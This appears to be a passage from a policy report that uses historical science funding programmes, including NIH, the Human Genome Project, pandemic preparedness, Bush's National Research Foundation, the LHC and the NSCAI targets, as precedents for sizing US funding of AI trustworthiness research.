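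The National Cancer Institute (NCI) calculates its proposed budget by taking the current appropriation and adding the cost of inflation and of research it considers ready to expand. For fiscal 2028, *Leading Progress Against Cancer* starts with the $7,352 million appropriated for 2026 and adds $402 million for inflation. It adds another $1,948 million for opportunities such as clinical trials, immunology and training, each of which would receive between $283 million and $577 million. The total is $9,702 million, 32% above the 2026 budget.

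A year earlier, the National Cancer Institute's *Leading Progress Against Cancer* for fiscal 2027 had put the best sum at $11,537 million. The 2028 figure was $1.8 billion lower, probably because of a change in when NIH pays for grants rather than a decline in scientific opportunity. If NIH sets aside all the money for a five-year grant of $500,000 a year at the start, the grant takes $2.5 million from the first year's budget. NIH was moving towards paying this way, and the 2027 figure included enough extra money to keep the number of grants steady during the change. The 2028 figure was based on the assumption that NIH would go no further. Anyone comparing two such budgets therefore has to check the payment rules first.

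Congress seldom provides anything close to the professional judgment budget. The House bill for 2027 would give NCI $7.4 billion, Goldberg reports in *House bill gives NCI $7.4 billion in FY 2027*. That is 64% of the institute's figure, but $110 million more than in 2026. The President's request would have added only $9 million.

An institute has little reason to name a low figure for its own needs, and NCI does not have to weigh cancer research against other government spending. The 2027 document gives totals under broad headings, such as $1,718 million for research on treatment, but not the number of grants or the cost of a trial, so outsiders can't check them. Still, legislators learn what the people running the programme would do with more money. Congress had no such estimate for CAISI when Representative Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment.

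### The doubling of the NIH budget, 1998 to 2003

In 1998 members of Congress from both parties wanted to double NIH's budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration decided to do it in five. Annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 66% after allowing for the rising cost of medical research. The budget then rose by only 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005 and was flat for the next two years, so by 2007 its real value had fallen by nearly 11%.

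*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examined how the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget affected researchers. It uses figures for the standard NIH grant, which pays for one scientist's research team, to illustrate the problem.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from newcomers | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
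| Awards to newcomers | 1,484 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Applications from experienced researchers | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to experienced researchers | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |

In 2006 NIH made fewer of these awards than in 1998, although its budget had almost doubled in cash terms. The average grant had grown, and commitments from the boom years probably took up much of the money. The success rate fell from 35% in 2003 to 24% in 2006 for experienced researchers, and from about one in five to one in seven for newcomers. Researchers responded by submitting more proposals. Presidential advisers had used the number of good proposals that go unfunded to argue for more cybersecurity research, but that number can rise because a budget has recently stopped growing.

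Young scientists suffered most. Laboratories had taken on many more postdocs, who do much of the hands-on research after finishing a doctorate, while the number of scientists leading their own laboratories barely changed. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, but by the 2000s only 20% to 30% could expect to. Young scientists' prospects had begun to worsen before the doubling. According to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article by the same two economists in Issues in Science and Technology, the average age at which a scientist first won a standard grant rose from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005. The extra money didn't reverse this trend, and it attracted more people into a career with too few senior posts.

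Medical schools had also expanded during the boom and hired researchers whose salaries depended on winning grants. When growth stopped, the schools had less money to run their enlarged laboratories and had to cut staff. NIH's own laboratories lost 9% of their lead scientists.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the damage with a model that economists use for investment in factories. The number of researchers a field must recruit in a year is

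recruits = researchers wanted this year − (1 − d) × researchers last year

where *d* is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave annually, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. If the government wants 2,000 researchers in five years, the field must grow by 200 a year, and in the fifth year it recruits 290. In the sixth year it needs only 100, so nearly two-thirds of the openings disappear at once. Growing to the same size over ten years would mean recruiting 195 in the last year, and the fall to 100 would be much gentler. Rapid growth also costs more per researcher, since a university that opens five laboratories at once has more than five times the disruption of opening one.

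The two economists therefore recommend choosing a target share of GDP for research and moving towards it gradually, with a reserve to support laboratories in years when funding is low. Congress has not increased NIH's budget steadily. Adjusted for economy-wide inflation, the agency's 2026 budget is about the same as its 2003 budget.

A field's absorptive capacity is how much money it can use well in a year, and AI trustworthiness research has less of it than advocates of crash programmes tend to assume. A programme can buy computing quickly, but finding experienced researchers who can supervise others takes longer. Raising CAISI's budget from about $11 million to $100 million in one year would be far more abrupt than anything NIH went through. However, CAISI is tiny compared with the AI industry and could hire people who are already trained, if it could pay them enough. The effects of a later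 cut would also differ, because most AI researchers could find work at a company. The government would lose most, since it would have to rebuild its team.

### What NIH research led to

It is hard to show that the doubling produced more science. The number of American biomedical papers kept growing at about the same pace as before, and a study cited by Freeman and Van Reenen found that scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant published only slightly more than those who narrowly missed one. Nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money, and paper counts do not measure quality.

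*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence of practical effects. NIH may fund fields where discoveries are already likely, so the economists used its funding rules to separate the effect of the money from the promise of the field. Expert committees score grant applications by scientific field, and each NIH institute then funds the applications for its disease in order of rank until its money runs out. Whether an application falls just above or below the cut-off is close to chance. In some years a research area, such as cell signalling in cancer, happened to have more of its borderline applications funded than expected, and the economists treated the extra funding as a natural experiment.

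They then traced links from grants to papers, and from papers to the patents that cited them, between 1980 and 2012. They also counted patents in the same areas that didn't cite NIH research, to check whether companies were doing less research of their own. An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 additional private patents, or one for every two or three grants. Half of those patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for.

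This is strong evidence for the kind of spillover that Nelson described in 1959, and it concerns borderline grants, which are the ones a larger budget would pay for. An evaluation confined to the original disease would miss half the effect. But a patent does not necessarily lead to a cure, and patents vary enormously in value. They would also be a poor measure for AI, where researchers often publish safety methods instead of patenting them. An AI funder could still copy the study's design if it kept the scores of the proposals it turned down.

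### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to map and read all the DNA in a human being, about three billion chemical "letters". Scientists proposed it in the mid-1980s, after new techniques had made it possible to handle much longer pieces of DNA. Teams were already mapping yeast and a small worm whose genome is roughly the size of one small human chromosome, so supporters could argue that the larger task was feasible. In 1988 a National Research Council committee recommended a specially funded effort, according to Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*.

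Cook-Deegan (1991) notes in *The Human Genome Project* that no patient group backed the project. Its supporters had to persuade budget officials and appropriators on scientific merit, and he expected this to put the project under more pressure than other medical research to deliver the results promised early on.

The $3 billion usually given as the cost of the Human Genome Project was the projected cost of thirteen years of genetics research, including studies of mice and flies, new instruments, and ethics research. Sequencing the human genome accounted for only a small part of it, so the implied price of a dollar per letter is too high. The yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to $3.7 billion for fiscal 1990 to 2003, or about $266 million a year. Inflation may account for much of the difference from the original projection.

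Funding grew from $87 million to $437 million. That is 13% a year, nearly as fast as NIH's budget grew during its doubling, but no comparable crash followed. The programme was small enough to recruit from the rest of biology, and its growth was spread over thirteen years. A new programme on AI trustworthiness could probably grow at that rate or faster for the same reason.

The Human Genome Project had a clear test of success, which was whether the sequence was complete, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003. Claims about its economic value are much weaker. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Economic Benefits* cites an estimate by the research organisation Battelle that genome sequencing and the related industry generated $796 billion of economic output between 1988 and 2010. The Scientist's *Billion Dollar Babies of the Human Genome* reported this as a return of $141 for every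 public dollar. The calculation includes the output of a whole industry, some of which would have developed without the project, and counts sales and wages as though they had cost nothing to produce. The foundation of a company that sold sequencing equipment was also involved in the study. An AI budget justified by a similar ratio would be easy to attack on these grounds.

### Biodefence and pandemic preparedness

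In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Vaccines against anthrax and smallpox had almost no private customers, so companies had little reason to develop them. In 2004 Congress approved Project BioShield, under which the government promised to buy them. The project set aside $5.6 billion for ten years, an average of $560 million a year. The measure of success was whether usable doses reached the national stockpile.

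The first large contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen, a small company, for a new anthrax vaccine. The government cancelled it in 2006 after the company missed a deadline. Because payment depended on delivery, taxpayers lost little, but the government got no new vaccine. A guaranteed buyer wasn't enough for a firm that couldn't afford years of development, and Congress created another agency that year to share those costs.

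Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 with about $10 billion and grew to around $18 billion by the end of the year. Its goal was 300 million doses, the first by January 2021. Officials backed several vaccines at once and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, much as the Manhattan Project had built plants for two bomb fuels. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December. The programme was not solely responsible for this result, because Pfizer had developed one of the two with an advance order from the government but no development money from Warp Speed.

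Earlier research also deserves much of the credit for the speed of COVID-19 vaccine development. According to the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), scientists could design vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic code because the government had funded nearly twenty years of work on related viruses. Most of the 26 virus families that infect humans are harder to control or less well understood than coronaviruses.

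That document was the Biden administration's plan for the next pandemic. It would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, according to The Hill's *White House unveils $65B pandemic preparedness plan*. That is $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. The White House compared this with annual spending of $20 billion on missile defence and $170 billion on preventing terrorism. It also put the American cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion, including deaths and illness. If a pandemic like that came every twenty years, the average loss would be $800 billion a year, and the plan would pay for itself by reducing that loss by about 1%.

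The weak point is the assumption that a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 happens every twenty years. The plan's own table of serious outbreaks since 1918 lists only three that killed more than 600,000 Americans, and one of those, HIV, did so over decades. If such disasters happen every fifty years, the average loss is $320 billion a year, and the plan has to prevent 2% to 3% of it to cover its cost. The White House argued that outbreaks were becoming more frequent, but the investment looks worthwhile at either frequency, provided that the research works.

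The plan also set targets, with regular exercises to check progress before a disaster happened. Scientists should be able to design, test and authorise a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days, compared with 314 for COVID-19, and factories should make enough for the whole country within 130 days.

Congress did not fund the plan. The administration wanted at least $15 billion to start, and NY1 (2021) reported that a group of senators had asked for $30 billion, but the spending law passed in August 2022 left the plan out. A month later, when more than a million Americans had died of COVID-19, the National Science and Technology Council's *First Annual Report on Progress Towards Implementation of AP3* (2022) still called for additional investment in all five parts of the plan.

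The table converts the sums with the same economy-wide price index as for the defence programmes, and the results are approximate.

| Programme | Main reason | Total in money of the time | Per year in 2025 dollars | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Act, 1972–77 | A feared disease | $3.7 billion | $3 billion | Survival and death rates |
| NIH at the end of the doubling, 2003 | Better health in general | $27 billion in one year | $45 billion | None beyond the spending target |
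| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | A new technical opportunity | $3.7 billion | $0.5 billion | A complete sequence |
| Project BioShield, 2004–13 | No private market | $5.6 billion | $0.8 billion | Doses in the stockpile |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | A pandemic under way | About $18 billion | $22 billion | 300 million doses |
| Pandemic plan of 2021 | Expected losses | $65.3 billion proposed | $8 billion to $11 billion | A vaccine in 100 days |

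### Pandemic preparedness as a precedent for AI

Advocates of cancer research could cite a death toll, about 330,000 Americans in 1970. Some ordinary AI failures, such as misread scans, can also be counted if hospitals report them, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate future ones. This may not be a serious obstacle to sizing a budget, because in 1971 the panel based the cancer budget on the rate of growth it thought the field could manage, not on the death toll. NCI's professional judgment budget works in much the same way today.

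A bigger handicap for AI research is that it has no patients to lobby for it. Letters and petitions for cancer research came to the White House throughout Nixon's presidency, according to the Nixon Library's *War on Cancer Subject Guide* (2023), and medical research still has full-time lobbyists. One group, ACT for NIH (2026), publicly thanked House appropriators in June for giving NIH $100 million more than in 2026. People harmed by an AI system may not know that it was involved, and they have little in common. Supporters of AI research are more like the genome scientists, who had to win support on the merits and promise a result that outsiders could check.

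The case for funding pandemic preparedness is the closest to the case for AI trustworthiness research. Both guard against events that may never happen while a given official is in office, and that could begin with an accident or a deliberate attack. Much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. The best idea to borrow is probably the timed exercise. A government could set a goal that, within a set number of days of a new model's release, its testers find the most dangerous ways to misuse it and developers have a working fix.

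The analogy with pandemics is weaker for deciding the size of an AI budget. Estimates that a pandemic occurs every twenty or fifty years are disputed, but they are based on a century of outbreaks, and there is no comparable record for AI. Governments can also make AI companies pay for some of the precautions, while a virus has no owner to charge.

Congress found $18 billion for Warp Speed within months once the danger was plain, but the money worked so quickly because scientists had already spent two decades studying that family of viruses. Even so, the United States lost $16 trillion by the White House's estimate. Warp Speed is therefore a poor argument for waiting until a danger is plain to fund research. If a dangerous AI system spread in days instead of months, there would be even less time to start the research afterwards.

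Preparedness is a poor model for sustaining funding, as the fate of the 2021 plan shows. BioShield's founders tried to solve this problem by setting aside ten years of funding while people still remembered the anthrax letters. Later Congresses moved part of the fund to other health programmes, but much of it remained available for vaccines and drugs long after the fear had faded. Advocates who expect the AI incidents of 2026 to bring in new money would be wise to ask for several years of funding at once.

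## How basic science programmes were justified and sized

Basic science seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind. Its advocates cannot point to an enemy or to patients, as defence and health advocates can, so they ask taxpayers to fund work whose benefits nobody can predict. Some research on AI trustworthiness needs the same argument.

### Vannevar Bush's argument and budget

In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, how science could serve the country in peacetime. Bush's answer, *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), is still the best-known case for public funding of basic research. It described basic research as "scientific capital", a stock of knowledge that industry, medicine and the armed forces draw on. Bush argued that nobody could predict what a given project would yield, but that some projects were certain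 to prove useful. He also argued that companies would apply new knowledge but not produce enough of it, which Nelson and Arrow later explained in economic terms. Finally, the United States had relied on European discoveries and could no longer do so because the war had ravaged Europe.

Bush proposed a new agency, the National Research Foundation, with the following budget.

| Division | First year, $ million | Fifth year, $ million |
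|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Natural sciences | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| National defence | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Scientific personnel and education | 7.0 | 29.0 |
| Publications and scientific collaboration | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Administration | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **33.5** | **122.5** |

The fifth-year total is roughly $1.7 billion in 2025 dollars. It equalled about 0.05% of 1945 GDP, and the same share of a $30 trillion economy would be about $16 billion.

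Bush described the figures as very rough. He asked how much money scientists could use well and did not calculate a return. In medicine, for example, he thought they could spend no more than $5 million effectively in the first year, and later perhaps $20 million a year. Only the education budget came close to a costed plan, which covered 24,000 undergraduate scholarships and 900 graduate fellowships. The $50 million for natural sciences was bold, since American colleges and universities had spent $31 million on all their scientific research in 1940.

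The budget started small because Bush believed that trained people were scarcer than money. The war had interrupted so many degrees that he expected the country to be short of about 17,000 researchers with advanced training by 1955. He also wanted the agency to be able to commit money for five years or longer. AI trustworthiness research has a similar shortage of experienced people, so Bush's way of setting the first year's budget suits it better than using a share of GDP.

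### What later governments did with the argument

Congress took five years to create the agency Bush had proposed, which became NSF. President Truman vetoed an earlier version in 1947 because it would not have let the President choose the director. Meanwhile, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and NIH expanded their own basic research, so NSF never became the single funder Bush had wanted. Its founding law capped its budget at $15 million a year, and it received $3.5 million for fiscal 1952. Bush's argument about scientific capital did not win NSF the funding he had proposed. The agency passed his fifth-year total only in fiscal 1959, when Congress, fearing Soviet competition after Sputnik, more than tripled its budget.

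Two studies in the 1960s tested Bush's claim and reached opposite results. The Pentagon's Project Hindsight traced the advances behind about 20 weapons systems and attributed only 0.3% of them to research with no practical aim. NSF then commissioned TRACES, which followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, and attributed about 70% of the key steps to such research. Each sponsor got the result it probably hoped for. The studies also covered different periods, with Hindsight looking back about 20 years and TRACES about 50. A reviewer who judges a basic research programme after five or ten years is likely to find little benefit, as Hindsight did, whatever the programme's eventual value.

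NSF's supporters have repeatedly won authorization for growth without the money to pay for it. A 2002 law set out to double the agency's budget over five years, but Physics Today reported that the request for fiscal 2005 was already well below that path. Congress then cut even that request. Physics Today's *R&D Budget Brings Modest Increases to Most Civilian R&D* quotes NSF's director, Arden Bement, as saying it was "a lot easier to write an authorization bill" than to appropriate the funds. The gap is now much wider. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, nearly five times what the President requested.

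In July 2026 Kratsios, the President's science adviser, invoked Bush when he presented the Genesis Mission to Congress, a programme worth more than $5 billion and meant to speed up research with AI. According to the House Science Committee, the Energy Department is connecting federal supercomputers, laboratories, data sets and AI models to try to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The programme had already funded nearly 300 projects, including work on genome design and nuclear energy, according to Riddle's *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*.

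The $5 billion for Genesis should not be counted in any baseline for AI trustworthiness research, because Genesis is not a safety programme. Much of it isn't additional science funding either. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies while total federal research funding falls.

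The historian Patrick McCray told Riddle that Roosevelt and Bush had stressed health and well-being, whereas Genesis is "fundamentally economic". This slightly overstates the contrast, because Bush also warned that a country without its own basic research would fall behind in world trade. A bigger difference is who chooses the research. Bush wanted universities to decide its scope and methods, but the Energy Department has published a list of 26 challenges for Genesis to address.

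### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which physicists smash protons together to study the forces of nature. CERN's member states fund it under an international treaty, and each pays a share based on its average national income over recent years. Germany therefore pays about a fifth, and small countries pay very little. They do not have to renegotiate their shares for every new machine.

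CERN paid for the collider from its regular budget and loans, without a special grant from its members. Dozens of countries contributed money and equipment for the detectors. CERN saved money by reusing the tunnel of an earlier accelerator and spread construction over fifteen years. The available budget therefore strongly influenced the design and timetable. CERN's *Economic Benefits of the LHC Research Program* puts the cost at €2.50 per taxpayer per year, which comes to about €1.1 billion a year across 430 million people.

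Economists later tried to work out whether the collider had been worth it. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, estimated its costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025 with the formula

net present value = sum over all years of (benefits − costs) ÷ (1 + r)^t + existence value

where *t* is the number of years from 2013 and *r* is a discount rate of 3%. At that rate, a benefit of €100 ten years later counts as about €74. Existence value is what people would pay just to know that a discovery has been made. The economists gave 19 uncertain quantities a range of possible values, then ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

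| Benefit | Approximate value, € billion | How the economists estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Training of students and young researchers | 5.5 | Higher salaries later in their careers |
| Technology | 5.3 | Suppliers' extra profits and free software |
| Existence value | 3.2 | A survey of 1,027 students |
| Visits, news and websites | 2.1 | The time and money people spent on them |
| Scientific papers that cite the collider's results | 0.3 | The cost of producing them |
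| **Total** | **16.4** | |

Costs were €13.5 billion, so the expected net gain was €2.9 billion, or about €1.20 of benefit for every euro spent. The chance that benefits exceeded costs was about 90%. Florio and Giffoni (2022) later estimated that chance at 94% for an upgrade of the collider, counting benefits up to 2038.

The positive result depends on fragile assumptions. Without the existence value, the collider would have an expected loss of about €0.3 billion. The economists estimated that value by asking students in four countries whether they would pay up to €2 a year for 30 years, then applying the answers to graduates across CERN's member states and beyond. Free software accounts for another €3.3 billion of the benefits. For one program, which simulates how particles pass through matter, the economists assumed that each centre that had not helped to write it would otherwise have paid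 the full development cost of €35 million. They also left out the salaries of the collider's scientists, assuming that the scientists' papers were worth what they cost to produce.

Other choices push the estimate down. Florio and colleagues assumed that people without a degree would pay nothing for the discoveries, and they gave no value to the discoveries' future uses. Stefano Forte, a physicist on the team, said in Symmetry's *The value of basic research* that "The main goal is priceless and therefore has no price attached". The study is therefore best read as a test of whether the by-products alone could repay the cost, and by its estimate they roughly could. The study came too late to influence the decision to build.

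A similar study of AI trustworthiness research could count training and free software more confidently than existence value. It would count students who learn to test models and then join an AI company as a benefit, even though the university loses them. But these by-products are a weak reason to choose this field over another, because almost any demanding technical research trains people and produces software.

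### Why the Superconducting Super Collider failed

The United States had planned a much larger collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, with a ring 87 kilometres around. President Reagan approved it in 1987. Its estimated cost rose from an initial $4.4 billion to $8.25 billion by 1991 and more than $11 billion by 1993. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel in Texas. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the LHC to 2025 and Beyond* (Florio, Sirtori and Forte, 2015) puts the Super Collider's total investment cost at about €13.5 billion, nearly the same as its figure for building and running the European collider until 2025.

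Rising costs were one of several problems for the collider. The Energy Department had counted on well over $1 billion from other countries but received almost nothing, partly because it had presented the project as a way to restore American leadership and had chosen the design and site itself. Members of Congress from other states lost interest once Texas won the site. Physicists in other fields testified that the collider would take money from their own work. With the Soviet Union gone and Congress trying to reduce the deficit, national prestige was a weaker argument. The International Space Station, which also had large overruns, survived a June 1993 House vote by one vote. It had contractors in many more states than the collider and several foreign partners.

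Congress had to approve funding for the collider every year as a single, conspicuous item, whereas its European rival was part of a continuing budget. A large public computing centre for AI safety research would face the same risk in Congress, though it would be easier to scale down, because half the planned chips would still be useful, unlike half a collider ring. Its sponsors would also benefit from signing up foreign partners before settling the design.

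### Nanotechnology and quantum science

Research on AI trustworthiness is spread across many agencies, so programmes that coordinate existing agencies are closer models than programmes to build one giant machine. One such programme was the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in January 2000 to study and build materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. He requested $495 million for fiscal 2001, up from about $270 million the year before, and Congress provided most of the increase.

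Officials had spent several years preparing. A working group from several agencies surveyed research abroad and asked scientists which problems were ready for more money. Its leader, Mihail Roco of NSF, forecast a world market of $1 trillion a year by 2015 for products using nanotechnology. Such forecasts helped win support but are hard to check, because an analyst can count a car with a nanotechnology coating at the price of the coating or of the whole car. A forecast of the market for "trustworthy AI" would have the same flaw.

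The initiative has no central research fund. Each agency requests its own budget and runs its own projects, some of them on health and environmental risks. A small office coordinates plans and publishes spending by agency and subject. A 2003 law authorized about $3.7 billion over four years for five of the agencies.

The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 authorized $1.275 billion over five years, or $255 million a year, for research into computers, sensors and communications that use quantum physics. The Energy Department could receive $125 million a year, enough for five research centres at up to $25 million each, while NIST could receive $80 million and NSF $50 million. Supporters argued that China and Europe were investing heavily and that a powerful quantum computer could break widely used encryption. Federal spending on the field rose from about $450 million in 2019 to about $1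 billion in 2022. These totals were well above the authorized sums, partly because they include defence research that the Act did not cover. The authorization ended in 2023, but Congress kept appropriating money.

The arrangement suits a field that needs NIST's measurement experts, NSF's universities and the Pentagon's security staff. Its weakness is that each agency's share can be cut separately. For fiscal 2027 the President proposed cutting NIST's quantum funding by $28 million, to $62 million, although Kratsios names quantum technology as a priority.

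Trustworthiness research needs its own heading in the published accounts, with a sum for each agency, so that Congress can see when an agency drops out. AI already has a coordinating law, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, so a new one is unnecessary.

The table converts the sums in the same way as the tables for defence and health.

| Programme | Main reason | Total in money of the time | Per year in 2025 dollars | Test of success |
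|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush's proposal, fifth year | Knowledge that industry would not produce | $122.5 million in one year | $1.7 billion | None |
| Large Hadron Collider, 1993–2025 | Fundamental physics | €13.5 billion | $0.7 billion | Finding or ruling out the Higgs boson |
| Super Collider, to 1993 | Physics and national leadership | $2 billion spent | $0.8 billion | The same, but never built |
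| Nanotechnology, 2001 | New industries | $464 million in one year | $0.8 billion | None |
| Quantum Act, 2019–23 | Competition and encryption | $1.275 billion authorized | $0.3 billion | None |

### Measured returns to research

Economists have also estimated the return on research in general. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), begin with a thought experiment. Suppose a country stopped all research for one year and its productivity did not grow that year. It would save the cost of the research but would be poorer in every later year. If research is the source of all growth in income per person, then

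benefit per dollar of research = (g ÷ r) ÷ s

where *g* is the yearly growth rate, *r* is the discount rate and *s* is research spending as a share of GDP. With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research at 2.7% of GDP, each dollar returns about $13.

That estimate is probably too high, because growth also requires investment in equipment, and research takes years to produce benefits. When Jones and Summers allowed for these factors, they found it difficult to get the return below about $4 per dollar. When they included better health and benefits to other countries, it could exceed $20. The method's great advantage is that it covers failed projects and spillovers between companies, which studies of individual successes miss. But it combines company and government research and gives an average return, so the next dollar could earn much less.

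Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied government research specifically in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised 2024). Budgets often change because of the state of the economy, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore went through the history of large changes in research appropriations at five agencies since the Second World War and picked out those made for other reasons, such as Sputnik. They then tracked business productivity for up to 15 years after each change.

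Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in non-defence research raised productivity, but most of the gain took around a decade or longer to appear. Their revised estimates imply a return of 140% to 210%, so adding a dollar to the stock of government research raises business output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year. The first version gave 150% to 300%, which shows how sensitive the result is to method. They found no comparable gain from defence research. Moretti and colleagues had more favourable findings, but they compared industries across many countries, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. The American defence budget also pays largely for developing particular weapons, which other businesses can seldom use.

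These studies are good evidence that governments spend too little on research overall, but they can't show that AI trustworthiness deserves more funding than chemistry. Multiplying CAISI's requested $16 million increase by four to promise $64 million in benefits would misuse them, especially since CAISI spends much of its money on testing. Productivity figures also miss much of what this research is for, because national accounts don't record the losses avoided when a new method prevents an AI system from causing a disaster.

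### Long-term research and urgent risks

Bush's argument fits some AI research well. Nobody has a complete theory of why large models learn what they do, or of when they will behave differently on new kinds of input. Such a theory might be useful to every developer, as might better methods for interpreting models.

Many advocates want a larger budget because they expect dangerous systems within a few years, but Bush warned that research "ceases to be basic if immediate results are expected". If the productivity gains from a grant made in 2027 arrive around 2037, they will come too late for a danger expected in 2029, and a legislator could reasonably ask why an emergency calls for a ten-year programme.

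Nobody knows when the most serious AI risks will arrive, so a government should prepare for both early and late dates. It can pay for testing and known defences on short contracts, and for theory and training on long grants. AI research can move faster than the historical average, since an experiment on a model can take days and companies can adopt a new training method in their next release, but a theory of learning might still take decades. Each part of the programme therefore needs its own justification and review date, because a two-year test of the theory work would probably repeat Project Hindsight's mistake.

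### The proposed cut to NSF

Universities do much of the long-term research, and NSF is the largest federal funder of their computing research. For fiscal 2027 the President asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 55%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. The proposed $4.8 billion cut is about 300 times the increase requested for CAISI.

NSF expects that the cut would reduce the share of applications it funds from 18% to 7%, according to the House Science Committee. Many of the additional proposals rejected would be good, since NSF's director told Congress in 2021 that the agency was funding only half of the proposals that deserved support. Researchers would spend more time on applications, and reviewers might well favour safe projects over unusual ones.

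The smaller budget would give AI $655.2 million, or 17% of the total. The House Science Committee reports that NSF's AI funding would fall from its 2025 level. The National Science and Technology Council's table shows a lower figure for 2025, $549.4 million of core AI research, but the $655.2 million probably includes AI work that the Council lists under other headings. The AI total also doesn't guarantee money for work on trustworthiness, because projects that use AI to discover materials count towards it too. Fewer grants would also mean fewer doctoral students, leaving CAISI and its British counterpart with fewer people to recruit a few years later.

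Congress may well refuse. For fiscal 2026 the President asked for a 57% cut, but appropriators made a small one, as FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported. Defence was the only area to gain research funding in that year's request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, and even that gain depended on supplemental money.

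Grants can still be delayed after Congress appropriates the money. At the July 2026 hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, Kovac reports. The administration has also proposed letting political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which projects receive federal grants, and in April the President dismissed all 22 members of NSF's governing board. Bush considered stable funding and scientific independence essential to basic research, but a university that hires staff for a five-year interpretability project can't currently rely on either.

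## Sizing by ratio and precedent

The quickest way to reach a budget figure is to take a share of a larger sum or match what another country or an earlier programme spent. Officials can do this without estimating risks or the cost of the work, and legislators easily understand the result. Many of the sums that advocates quote for AI trustworthiness and security research come from such rules.

### One-third, and 5% to 10%

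*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposes the highest percentage. It calls for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper was written by 25 researchers, including three Turing Award winners, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

They point out that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. They argue that problems such as interpretability won't disappear when companies train larger models, and that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. These points support spending more than governments do now, but they would support a fifth or a half just as well as a third. The paper comes closest to deriving the figure when it remarks that a third would be "comparable to" what funders spend on making AI more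 capable, so the figure is an expert judgement about priorities. Eligible work also includes reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks and influence campaigns, so a funder could reach a third without spending much on making the models themselves reliable.

Kraprayoon thinks his plan could start without new funds if agencies redirected 5% to 10% of their AI research money. It would start on a smaller scale, with his $40 million fellowship cut to a pilot of $5 million to $10 million. But he also wants Congress to provide dedicated funding, partly so that the fellowship survives changes of staff. The 5% to 10% is a guess at what agencies could spare, not an estimate of the right size for the whole programme. Researchers on other AI projects would also lose whatever money the new programme gained.

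### The $32 billion target

The most widely quoted funding target for American AI research as a whole also came from simple arithmetic. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) urged Congress to double non-defence AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026.

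NSCAI started from about $1 billion in fiscal 2020 and doubled it five times, reaching $32 billion in 2026. (The text recommends doubling every year, which would have given $64 billion by 2026, but the *Funding Recommendation Table* starts with $2 billion in 2022.) NSCAI justified the final sum by noting that it would bring AI close to federal spending on biomedical research, citing NIH's 2020 budget of $41 billion. The comparison shows how important the commissioners thought AI was, but not what AI researchers would do with the money. Even NIH's troubled doubling took five years, whereas NSCAI proposed a sixteenfold increase in four.

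All figures in the funding table are labelled as initial estimates, but Schmidt and his vice-chair wrote that an extra $40 billion a year in federal spending probably "underplays" the need, as Peterson reported in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (2021).

Even full funding would not have settled how much went to trustworthiness, because the commission didn't divide the money among its eleven research priorities. These included testing, robustness and risk assessment, as well as computer vision, simulation and more general AI. The commission did give separate figures for a few related items, including $25 million for AI test beds at NIST and $1.2 million for independent centres to test national security systems that might affect people in the United States.

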